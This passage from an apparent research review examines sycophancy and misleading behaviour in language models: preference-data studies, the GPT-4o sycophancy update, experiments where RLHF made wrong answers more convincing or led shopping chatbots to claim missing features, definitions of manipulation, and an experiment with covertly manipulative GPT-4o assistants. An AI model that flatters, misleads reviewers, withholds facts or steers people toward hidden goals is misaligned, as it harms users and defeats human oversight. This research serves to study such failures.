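An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

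Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and scored possible replies with the reward model behind Claude 2. A persuasive endorsement of the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so detail may have raised the endorsements' scores more than agreement did. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because another reward model had rated each endorsement the best of 4,096 attempts.

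Crowdworkers who compared the endorsements with corrections that came with explanations usually chose the corrections, though less often when the misconception was harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake and could not look anything up. Those who chose an endorsement therefore probably did so because they found its argument convincing, not because they wanted to hear that they were right.

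A more recent analysis by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, covers three datasets and separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. In the table, a positive number means that people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, and the number is the difference in percentage points:

| Claims in the prompt | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Ordinary users (Chatbot Arena) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
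|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since people should prefer an answer that agrees with a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that this preference could still teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded. Ordinary users also strongly favoured agreeable answers when they made invalid moral claims.

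### Whether preference training is the main cause

Although preference training can reward agreement, it may not be what makes a model sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning and found that some kinds increased, including repeating users' mistakes. But the model was already sycophantic when this stage began. When they instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

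The strongest evidence against blaming preference training comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three families of small open models at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

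Much of the sycophancy appeared earlier, when the models learned from demonstrations of good answers. Scores on a benchmark of social sycophancy, which covers behaviors such as validating users and accepting their assumptions, rose from 41–53% for the original models to 74–84% by the end of this stage. On a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, one model family's largest increase came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

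These results are compatible with the theory, which predicts an increase only when the reward favours endorsement. One model already agreed with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three families, the models' internal signal for sycophancy was stronger in the answers people preferred than in those they rejected. So the preference data rewarded sycophancy, even though training on it had a small and inconsistent effect on behaviour.

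Human approval may also have influenced the models through the demonstrations, since leading AI models wrote many of them and had been through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. Their models also learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently. Either way, training produces the sycophancy, which is the point the argument about reviewers depends on, but correcting the ratings alone would probably not remove it.

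### Ordinary users and paid annotators

A paid annotator usually follows instructions to judge an answer for somebody else, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own question, often about their own work or opinions. The user can also leave without rating anything. An annotator who can't check the facts rewards whatever sounds convincing, and a user may do the same, but the user also has a personal reason to like agreement.

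The +23.4-point result among Chatbot Arena users fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. These users' preference for agreeable answers also rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while the crowdworkers' preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9. However, the datasets contain different prompts and different models' answers, and crowdworkers preferred agreement slightly more than users did overall. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were also asked to choose as if they had written the requests, so they were not entirely detached judges.

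Developers have found other quirks of user feedback hard to handle. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. They tended not to reward clarifying questions, so a reward model trained on their clicks favoured long answers. The developers decided against optimizing for these signals directly and used them only as extra scores for ranking answers.

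*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that developers trained to earn "Love" reactions, which began to overuse the phrase "bye, sending love!". The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most aggressively trained version, which sometimes said it repeatedly. A goodbye is harmless, but the chatbot picked it up because it often appeared in messages that people had liked, and it might pick up agreement for the same reason.

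Users don't always reward more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated a version told to put accuracy before agreement lower than the ordinary version, by 0.78 points for respect and 0.52 for trust on five-point scales, but they rated two deliberately sycophantic versions no higher. Ratings like these would discourage a developer from making the ordinary model more independent and give little reason to make it more sycophantic. The accuracy instructions may also have changed the chatbot's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

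A clerk who reviews figures at work has a duty to judge them accurately, as an annotator does, but may also have a personal stake in the answer, as a user does. If the firm trained its software on the clerk's approvals, both the duty and the stake would affect the reward.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge might avoid some of this, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, but the judge's instructions can also affect how much the model agrees with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges that emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with judges that de-emphasized those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

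### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

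The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report a comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the clicks.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The tests required for release didn't measure sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and it released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

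The user test was poorly suited to catching this problem because, like the new reward, it relied on whether people liked the answers. If users' liking for agreement had distorted the training, it would distort the test in the same direction. Only the expert testers noticed anything, and they were overruled on the basis of the numbers.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had watched people use the model for two days and concluded that its behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

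### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Sycophancy has persisted since then. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions and found that it agreed with users' stated opinions between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When they showed it two opposing accounts of the same personal conflict, it told both sides they were not in the wrong in 25% of cases. In 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, it gave more positive feedback on a piece of work after the user said they liked it.

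After a simulated user had repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the ordinary version answered 59.6% of questions correctly, compared with 81.9% for the version told to prioritize accuracy. The two did about equally well when nobody pushed for an answer, so the ordinary version scored lower under pressure because it gave in, not because it knew less. Information about the user can also increase inappropriate agreement, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models when a matching user profile was placed just before the question.

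Other measurements are more favourable. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found low average sycophancy across several generations of Google's Gemini models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but mentions "wet blanket" responses as a drawback.

The evidence conflicts on whether newer models agree with and flatter users more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no substantial trend in that direction. But a Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. The study found that nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to go along with users had grown stronger.

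Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, cites evidence that scores change substantially when a user phrases a belief as a question instead of asserting it. It also warns that researchers usually rely on an AI judge to score sycophancy without checking whether people would agree with its verdicts. A firm that wants to know how often its software will agree with a clerk's mistakes would do better to test the software on the firm's own tables, including the clerk's wrong estimate in some prompts and no estimate in others.

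## Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch

A wrong answer can win approval by agreeing with the user or by offering a better argument, which may convince even a reviewer with no stake in the question. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing by having people check a model's answers from before and after training. People accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers after training, but another group later found serious faults in part of the experiment.

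### True, human and proxy reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. For the clerk's emissions figures, the true reward is whether a figure is right, as experts with unlimited time would establish. The human reward is whether a clerk with a few minutes approves it. Training uses a proxy reward, usually a reward model's score, in place of the clerk's verdict.

A model can score well on the proxy reward with output that people find absurd. For example, one summarizing model earned high marks on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries. This does little harm because reviewers reject the output. It is worse when the proxy reflects people's own weaknesses, because output that exploits the proxy may then fool reviewers too. The proxy and human rewards then rise together while the true reward stays the same.

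Wen and colleagues call this "unintended" sophistry because nobody set out to produce it. In studies that induce misleading behaviour on purpose, researchers tell a model to deceive people, train it on examples of bad behaviour, or design a reward for it to abuse. Such studies can show that a model is able to mislead reviewers, but not that ordinary training produces a model that does.

### Checking answers against the clock

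In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of nearly 4,000 words, then argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes, too little time to read it all. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on tests they wrote. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem.

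The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and another with a general reward model based on users' choices in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This proxy matched evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

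| Task and proxy reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reanalyses the result, puts the change at −1.8 points for the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

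Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 for each task. The reading questions had two possible answers, so the model must have given the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument can explain the difference in how often evaluators accepted it. The comparison is less clear for code, because one wrong program can be closer to correct than another. But the trained model's programs weren't always closer. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, and still passed every test the evaluator wrote.

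Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models. On code, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues had dismissed 10 of the 45 people they first hired for the reading task, in particular those who agreed with the model blindly, so ordinary reviewers may be easier to mislead than the ones in this study.

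The evaluators' comments give some idea of what convinced them. On the reading questions, the trained model's arguments were consistent and seemed well supported, although some of the evidence was selective or invented. The original model also invented evidence, but it often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. In both cases, training removed signs that people use to recognise bad work, without improving the work.

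### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true reward and had people check the answers to 160 of the same questions. The models answered correctly more often, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the proxy rewards. On code, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the code was correct.

The reading result is harder to interpret because some of the protection came from evaluators doubting the model generally, which would also make them reject right answers. Training rewarded the right choice and ignored the explanation, so the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often answered "unsure", which counted as not approving. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024) similarly found that optimizing only for correct answers could make solutions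 to school mathematics problems harder to follow.

Human approval rose only slightly, or fell, when Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward. A developer who compared the models by human ratings could easily have picked the one that was wrong more often.

A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, did little better than chance at spotting flawed programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained. A similar, earlier probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Perhaps Wen and colleagues' model had no internal signal marking its wrong answers as wrong. One might expect this if the model, like a chatbot that learns to agree, exploited people's weaknesses without aiming to.

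### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as a plan to build on this experiment. The researchers reran the reading task with the general reward model and without human evaluators, and again the proxy reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B 88.5% of the time.

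The cause was in the training code, which cut each story given to the model to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the story.

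Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both. This required a newer model with room for longer texts, Llama 3.1, and they also had it reason before answering and used prompts that separated genuine quotations from unverified ones. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. (The training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%.)

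The shortened stories may not be the whole explanation, though. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They count this as the end of reward hacking, which they define as a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy. But reward hacking ended while the information was still missing, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for it. Flat accuracy also doesn't rule out growing persuasiveness. Accuracy was nearly flat in the original experiment too, and the alarming result there was how people reacted to the wrong answers. Only a rerun with human evaluators could show whether that had changed.

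Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because reviewers in a hurry can't read long documents and a judge without the document fairly represents them. They added that they had never rewarded or prompted deception, and that popular training software often shortens texts.

This reply has some merit, because a rater who compares two long answers about a legal contract probably hasn't read the contract. But the evaluators in the experiment did have the passage and could check a suspicious quotation against it, while the reward model could not. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have studied a "standard RLHF pipeline". Because the reward model was deliberately not shown the passage, the experiment is a useful demonstration of what flawed supervision can do, but weaker evidence of what normal training does.

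Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they reran only one of the three set-ups. They agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in practice with systems trained on users' feedback, a kind of training that contributed to the GPT-4o episode. Their doubts are about training on annotators' ratings, and about whether the increases Wen and colleagues measured are anywhere near the normal size.

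The programming result is more reliable. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. If a reviewer had 50 wrong programs to check, the reported rates would mean approving about 24 of them instead of 15. The choice of reward limits this result, because programs only had to pass two easy tests and a company training a coding model can run far more. The experiment shows what happens when the checks during training are about as limited as the reviewer's own.

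### When the model has the facts and the judge doesn't

Another set of experiments suggests that models can learn to persuade even when they have the information they need to find the right answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper couldn't. A larger AI model played the shopper and rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. As training went on, these ratings rose while the shoppers' benefit fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing.

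Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use either a chatbot trained on such immediate ratings or one trained on ratings the simulated shopper gave after seeing how the purchase might turn out. People initially rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rates were 64% for the first and 23% for the second. People could not tell from the conversation which chatbot was misleading them. The study did not include an untrained chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from harm done by immediate ratings and how much from the benefit of hindsight.

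*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, does compare behaviour before and after training. It measures how often a chatbot told the shopper that a product had the feature they wanted. When the chatbot's information didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after training on immediate satisfaction. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had not become nearly as confused about the facts as its claims implied, but had mostly stopped reporting them.

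*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a general reason to expect this when a judge sees only part of the evidence. Let $J$ be the true average quality of a system's work and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the quality that the judge perceives. Let $E^{+}$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates the work and $E^{-}$ the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}.$$

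Suppose training on the judge's ratings produces a system that looks better than the best one but is actually worse. Its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower, so its $E^{+} - E^{-}$ must be larger. Either the judge overestimates its work more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less while quality falls, which the paper calls overjustification. Leaving out an awkward footnote would be deceptive inflation. An example of overjustification would be software that wrote elaborate proofs of easy figures and so had less time for the hard ones. The theorem doesn't establish how large either effect will be.

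The experiments on reading and shopping fit together if one sorts them by who had the facts during training:

| Who had the facts | Experiment | What training did |
|---|---|---|
| Usually neither model nor judge | Wen and colleagues, reading | Accuracy flat, false acceptance up about 24 points |
| The model but not the judge | Liang and colleagues, shopping | False claims about missing features up from 11.8% to 67.9% |
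| Both | Chandna and colleagues, reading | Accuracy up from 49% to 72%, no human check |

Training therefore favours persuasion when neither the model nor the judge can tell what is true, and it can do so even when only the judge can't tell. How often real training meets these conditions is uncertain. A rater can check simple arithmetic in seconds, and a computer can test much of the code that models write. But a rater with ten minutes to assess a long research report is more like the reward model without the story. All these experiments also used small models, and the shopping experiments trained them on ratings from an AI system playing the customer.

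### What carries over to new work

Reviewers see output that nobody rated during training, so a judge's mistake during training matters to them only if its effects carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which kinds of mistakes have effects that carry over. In 814 training runs, they taught small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", mostly with AI judges providing the reward.

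When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model mostly memorized that answer for that one question. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the model they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. A preference about form did carry over, however. When the judge rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

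If human approval works the same way, one wrong emissions figure that a rater let through will do little lasting damage, but raters' preference for confident, tidy explanations will affect everything the system writes. That would help explain why evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were misled on questions the model had not trained on.

A judge's doubts about a whole category also carried over to the model it trained. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model it trained then said "I don't know" to 98% of new questions of this kind that it could answer before training. It hadn't forgotten the capitals, because it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly when "I don't know" was blocked. If confirmation bias led a firm's clerks to keep rejecting figures that showed emissions rising, software trained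 on their verdicts might similarly learn to avoid reporting rises. Nobody has shown this with human judges, and the categories in the experiment were much more clearly defined than "figures the clerk didn't expect".

### Persuasion without flattery

Wen and colleagues did not measure confirmation bias or the desire for validation separately, and their experiment gave little opportunity for either to affect the evaluators' judgments. The evaluators judged questions about unfamiliar texts and programming problems, with none of their own work or opinions at stake. The model received no information about their beliefs and had no reason to compliment them. Shapira and colleagues' theory of when training increases agreement also doesn't directly apply, because the questions contained no belief for the model to endorse.

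Automation bias may have contributed, since evaluators knew they were judging a model's work. But no evaluators judged the same answers with a human's name attached or answered the questions without seeing the model's argument. Some of the false acceptances could simply reflect how hard it is to find the flaw in a convincing argument in three minutes.

If evaluators had given their own answers before seeing the model's, it would have been easier to tell whether training made the model more convincing specifically when it confirmed a wrong answer they already held, or more convincing whatever they already thought.

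## When a system counts as manipulating a reviewer, and whether it can target one

A convincing wrong answer can get past a reviewer whether or not the system that wrote it counts as manipulative, but the distinction helps predict what happens next. If the reviewer approved a wrong figure because its explanation happened to read well, the next error may come with a clumsy explanation and get caught. A system that picks explanations to suit the reviewer will keep doing so, and will pick different ones for a reviewer with different leanings.

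### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe three main proposals: influence that bypasses reason, pressure that falls short of coercion, and trickery. Their own account is closest to trickery. They argue that manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying.

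Persuasion and coercion are both done openly. A software supplier who shows a clerk the footnote that supports a figure is using persuasion, and one who threatens to complain to the clerk's manager is using coercion. A supplier who finds out what the clerk forecast and shows only the evidence that makes the forecast look right is manipulating the clerk, even if all the evidence is genuine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes.

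Carroll and colleagues were writing about AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They sort the existing definitions by four features:

| Feature | Meaning | Example with the clerk's software |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour earns the system more reward in training | Raters scored agreeable answers higher |
| Intent | One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective | It picks an explanation because it expects the clerk to accept it |
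| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence them | The clerk doesn't know that the explanations vary with the reader |
| Harm | The person ends up worse off than without the behaviour | The clerk signs off a wrong figure |

An incentive to manipulate reviewers doesn't guarantee that a system will do so, because it may never try manipulation during training. A system with no such incentive could also mislead someone by chance.

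### The dispute over intent

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues cite a weaker view, on which a manipulator needs only to be pursuing some aim and to be reckless about how it does so. They also cite a definition for language models that leaves intent out.

Intent is hard to measure in a language model because the usual accounts of it depend on what the system expects and values, which nobody can observe directly. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent covers too much. A system trying things at random during training may once mislead a person in a way that happens to earn reward, and calling that manipulation seems wrong. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise uses intent to separate chance from a systematic pattern, and adds that this doesn't require a machine to reason as people do.

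One approach that Carroll and colleagues describe treats a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. This avoids looking inside the system. Suppose the clerk became suspicious of compliments and started rejecting figures that came with one. If the software then stopped giving compliments, it had probably been giving them for their effect. But software that its developers retrain every week on the clerk's approvals would also drop the compliments, without anything resembling a plan, so the approach detects responsiveness better than it detects intent.

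An error harms the people who use the data just as much if nobody intended it. For the argument about reviewers, it is therefore more useful to separate three grades than to draw one line around manipulation:

- **An error that happens to please.** The software misreads a digit, and the wrong figure shows the fall in emissions that the clerk expected.
- **Exploitation without aim.** Raters approved of tidy explanations without checking them, so training made the software's explanations tidier, including those for wrong figures.
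- **Targeted exploitation.** The software has inferred from this clerk's past corrections that the clerk expects falls, and it gives the clerk a wrong figure for that reason.

Susser and colleagues' definition clearly excludes the misread digit and probably excludes the tidy explanations, since nobody intended either. A definition that doesn't require intent could include the tidy explanations, provided they were covert and did harm.

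### A test with two questions

An evaluator can tell whether a system is exploiting a reviewer's leaning by asking whether its output would change if the leaning were different but the facts were the same. If it would, the next question is whether the system would disclose the reason.

Holding the facts fixed is hard because reviewers' opinions can contain information. If a clerk writes "about 40,000 tonnes, I phoned the company", good software should take the figure into account. But "I'm hoping for about 40,000 tonnes" gives no evidence about the company's emissions, so the software should give the same answer to a clerk who hopes for 60,000.

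Suppose a firm runs its software on the same 1,000 tables for two clerks, one who hopes that emissions fell and one who hopes that they rose. The software makes 50 errors in each run. For the first clerk, 40 of the errors make emissions look too low and 10 make them look too high, and for the second clerk those numbers are reversed. Both runs would get the same score on an accuracy test. But if each clerk approves 60% of the errors that match their hopes and 40% of the others, each approves 28 errors, compared with 25 if the errors had split evenly.

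The question about disclosure is needed because many adaptations are harmless. If software leaves out definitions because a clerk is experienced, telling the clerk why does no harm. If it leaves out a footnote because the clerk would otherwise have rejected the figure, telling the clerk would defeat the purpose. The firm shouldn't rely on the software's own explanation, which may be wrong. It is safer to show reviewers the suspected reason alongside the output and see whether they still approve.

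Covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, according to *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, but relying on it sometimes misleads. For example, telling participants in Cheng and colleagues' study that their advice came from an AI system did not weaken the advice's influence. Influence that persists after disclosure may still exploit a bias.

If a firm varies only the reviewer, the test also misses tidy explanations that appeal to everyone, because they look the same whoever reads them. Detecting that kind of exploitation would require varying the raters, for instance by training a second model on ratings from people who checked every source. The test also misses a system that pushes everybody towards the same hidden goal, because its output won't change much with the reader's leaning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation by that hidden goal, and most of the experiments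 on people have studied goals of this kind.

Ordinary sycophancy falls near the border between untargeted and targeted exploitation. A chatbot that repeats a clerk's stated opinion adapts its answer to the clerk, but it doesn't need to infer what the clerk would accept. This would look more like targeting if the chatbot also adapted its answer to indirect clues, such as which figures the clerk had rejected last month.

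### Four hard cases

Suppose the software misreads a table and explains its wrong figure to a clerk in confident, fluent prose. If it would have written the same thing for any clerk, it isn't targeting this one. Whether the fluency exploits the clerk depends on how the software acquired it. If the software writes fluently about everything because it learned from well-edited text, it has made an error that happens to please the clerk. If raters rewarded fluency because it stopped them looking for mistakes, the software is exploiting the clerk without targeting them, even though the page looks the same in both cases.

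A true but one-sided summary is harder to judge. Suppose the software lists three real reasons why emissions fell but omits that the company sold its dirtiest factory. If it would have mentioned the factory to a clerk who hoped for a rise, the selection depends on the reader, and fact-checking the three reasons wouldn't reveal that. But if every clerk gets the same three reasons because the software has room for only three, the summary is merely bad. The firm can't tell which is true from one summary, so it needs to compare summaries of the same report for clerks who want different things.

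Flattery can also help a true claim get accepted. The software might have the right figure, detect that it contradicts the clerk's estimate, and praise the estimate's careful method so that the clerk will accept the correction. This exploits a leaning, because the software wouldn't praise a clerk who had no estimate to defend, and the praise would probably stop working if the software disclosed the reason for it. But the clerk approves a correct figure, so the false acceptance rate doesn't rise.

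Susser and colleagues would still see a harm, because they think manipulation damages the process of deciding even when it leaves people better off. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous and that anyone who claims a technology undermines autonomy has to show it empirically. The firm has a more practical reason to object. If the clerk approved the figure because of the praise, the same praise might have led the clerk to approve a wrong one, so the clerk's signature is weaker evidence that the figure is right.

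Finally, an operator can tune a tool for approval. A firm might try five versions of its software and keep the one whose figures the clerks reject least often. That version may be the most accurate, or it may put the footnotes where nobody looks. None of the versions has any information about the clerks, so at worst the software exploits them without an aim. The useful question is whether the firm would have kept the same version if its clerks had read the footnotes.

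Any recklessness in that case is the firm's. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intent doesn't excuse its designers. They also warn that a company that repeatedly retrains and tunes a recommender system can push it towards manipulation that increases profits, even if no single round of training rewards it. A firm that chooses software by approval rates is following the same process more slowly.

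### Steering people towards a hidden goal

Early evidence that a program could steer individuals came from simple games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people's choices, trained a second program to steer that network, and then tested the second program on people. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options while the program controlled when each gave a reward. It had to assign both options the same number of rewards, but by adapting the timing to each player's choices, it got people to pick the target option about 70% of the time. Controlling the rewards gave the program far more power than software that only shows a clerk a figure.

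Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI assistant could steer people's choices through conversation. Their 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

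One group of participants had a neutral assistant. A second group had a manipulative assistant with a hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful option. A third group had the same manipulative assistant, which was also given a list of established psychological strategies.

| Decision and assistant | Shifted to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Participants who mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
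|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Financial, manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Financial, with strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, with strategies | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for harmful shifts with the neutral and manipulative assistants in financial decisions. With those figures the gap is about 27 percentage points instead of 33, which is still large.)

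The list of strategies added almost nothing to the number of harmful choices. With the list, participants' ratings shifted somewhat more in the financial situations and less in the emotional ones. The comparison measures only what a written list adds to a model that can probably come up with tactics without one, so it doesn't show that tactics are useless. GPT-4o's training data presumably included a great deal about persuasion, and the plain manipulative assistant was also instructed to consider each participant's vulnerabilities.

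In the financial group, more people suspected the assistant that had the list. The percentages fit groups of 38, which would mean 11 people compared with 5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Most participants noticed nothing, whether or not the assistant had the list, and more than three quarters of those with a manipulative assistant described it as helpful.

The experiment can't show how much the assistants gained by adapting to individuals, because every assistant, including the neutral one, had the participant's scores on a short personality test. There was no manipulative assistant without the scores to compare against. Sabour and colleagues found that the assistant with the list changed its tactics with the topic. It used urgency more in financial conversations and relied more on making people feel good in emotional ones. An assistant can adapt to a topic in this way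 without knowing anything about the person.

### Over 10,000 people and a newer model

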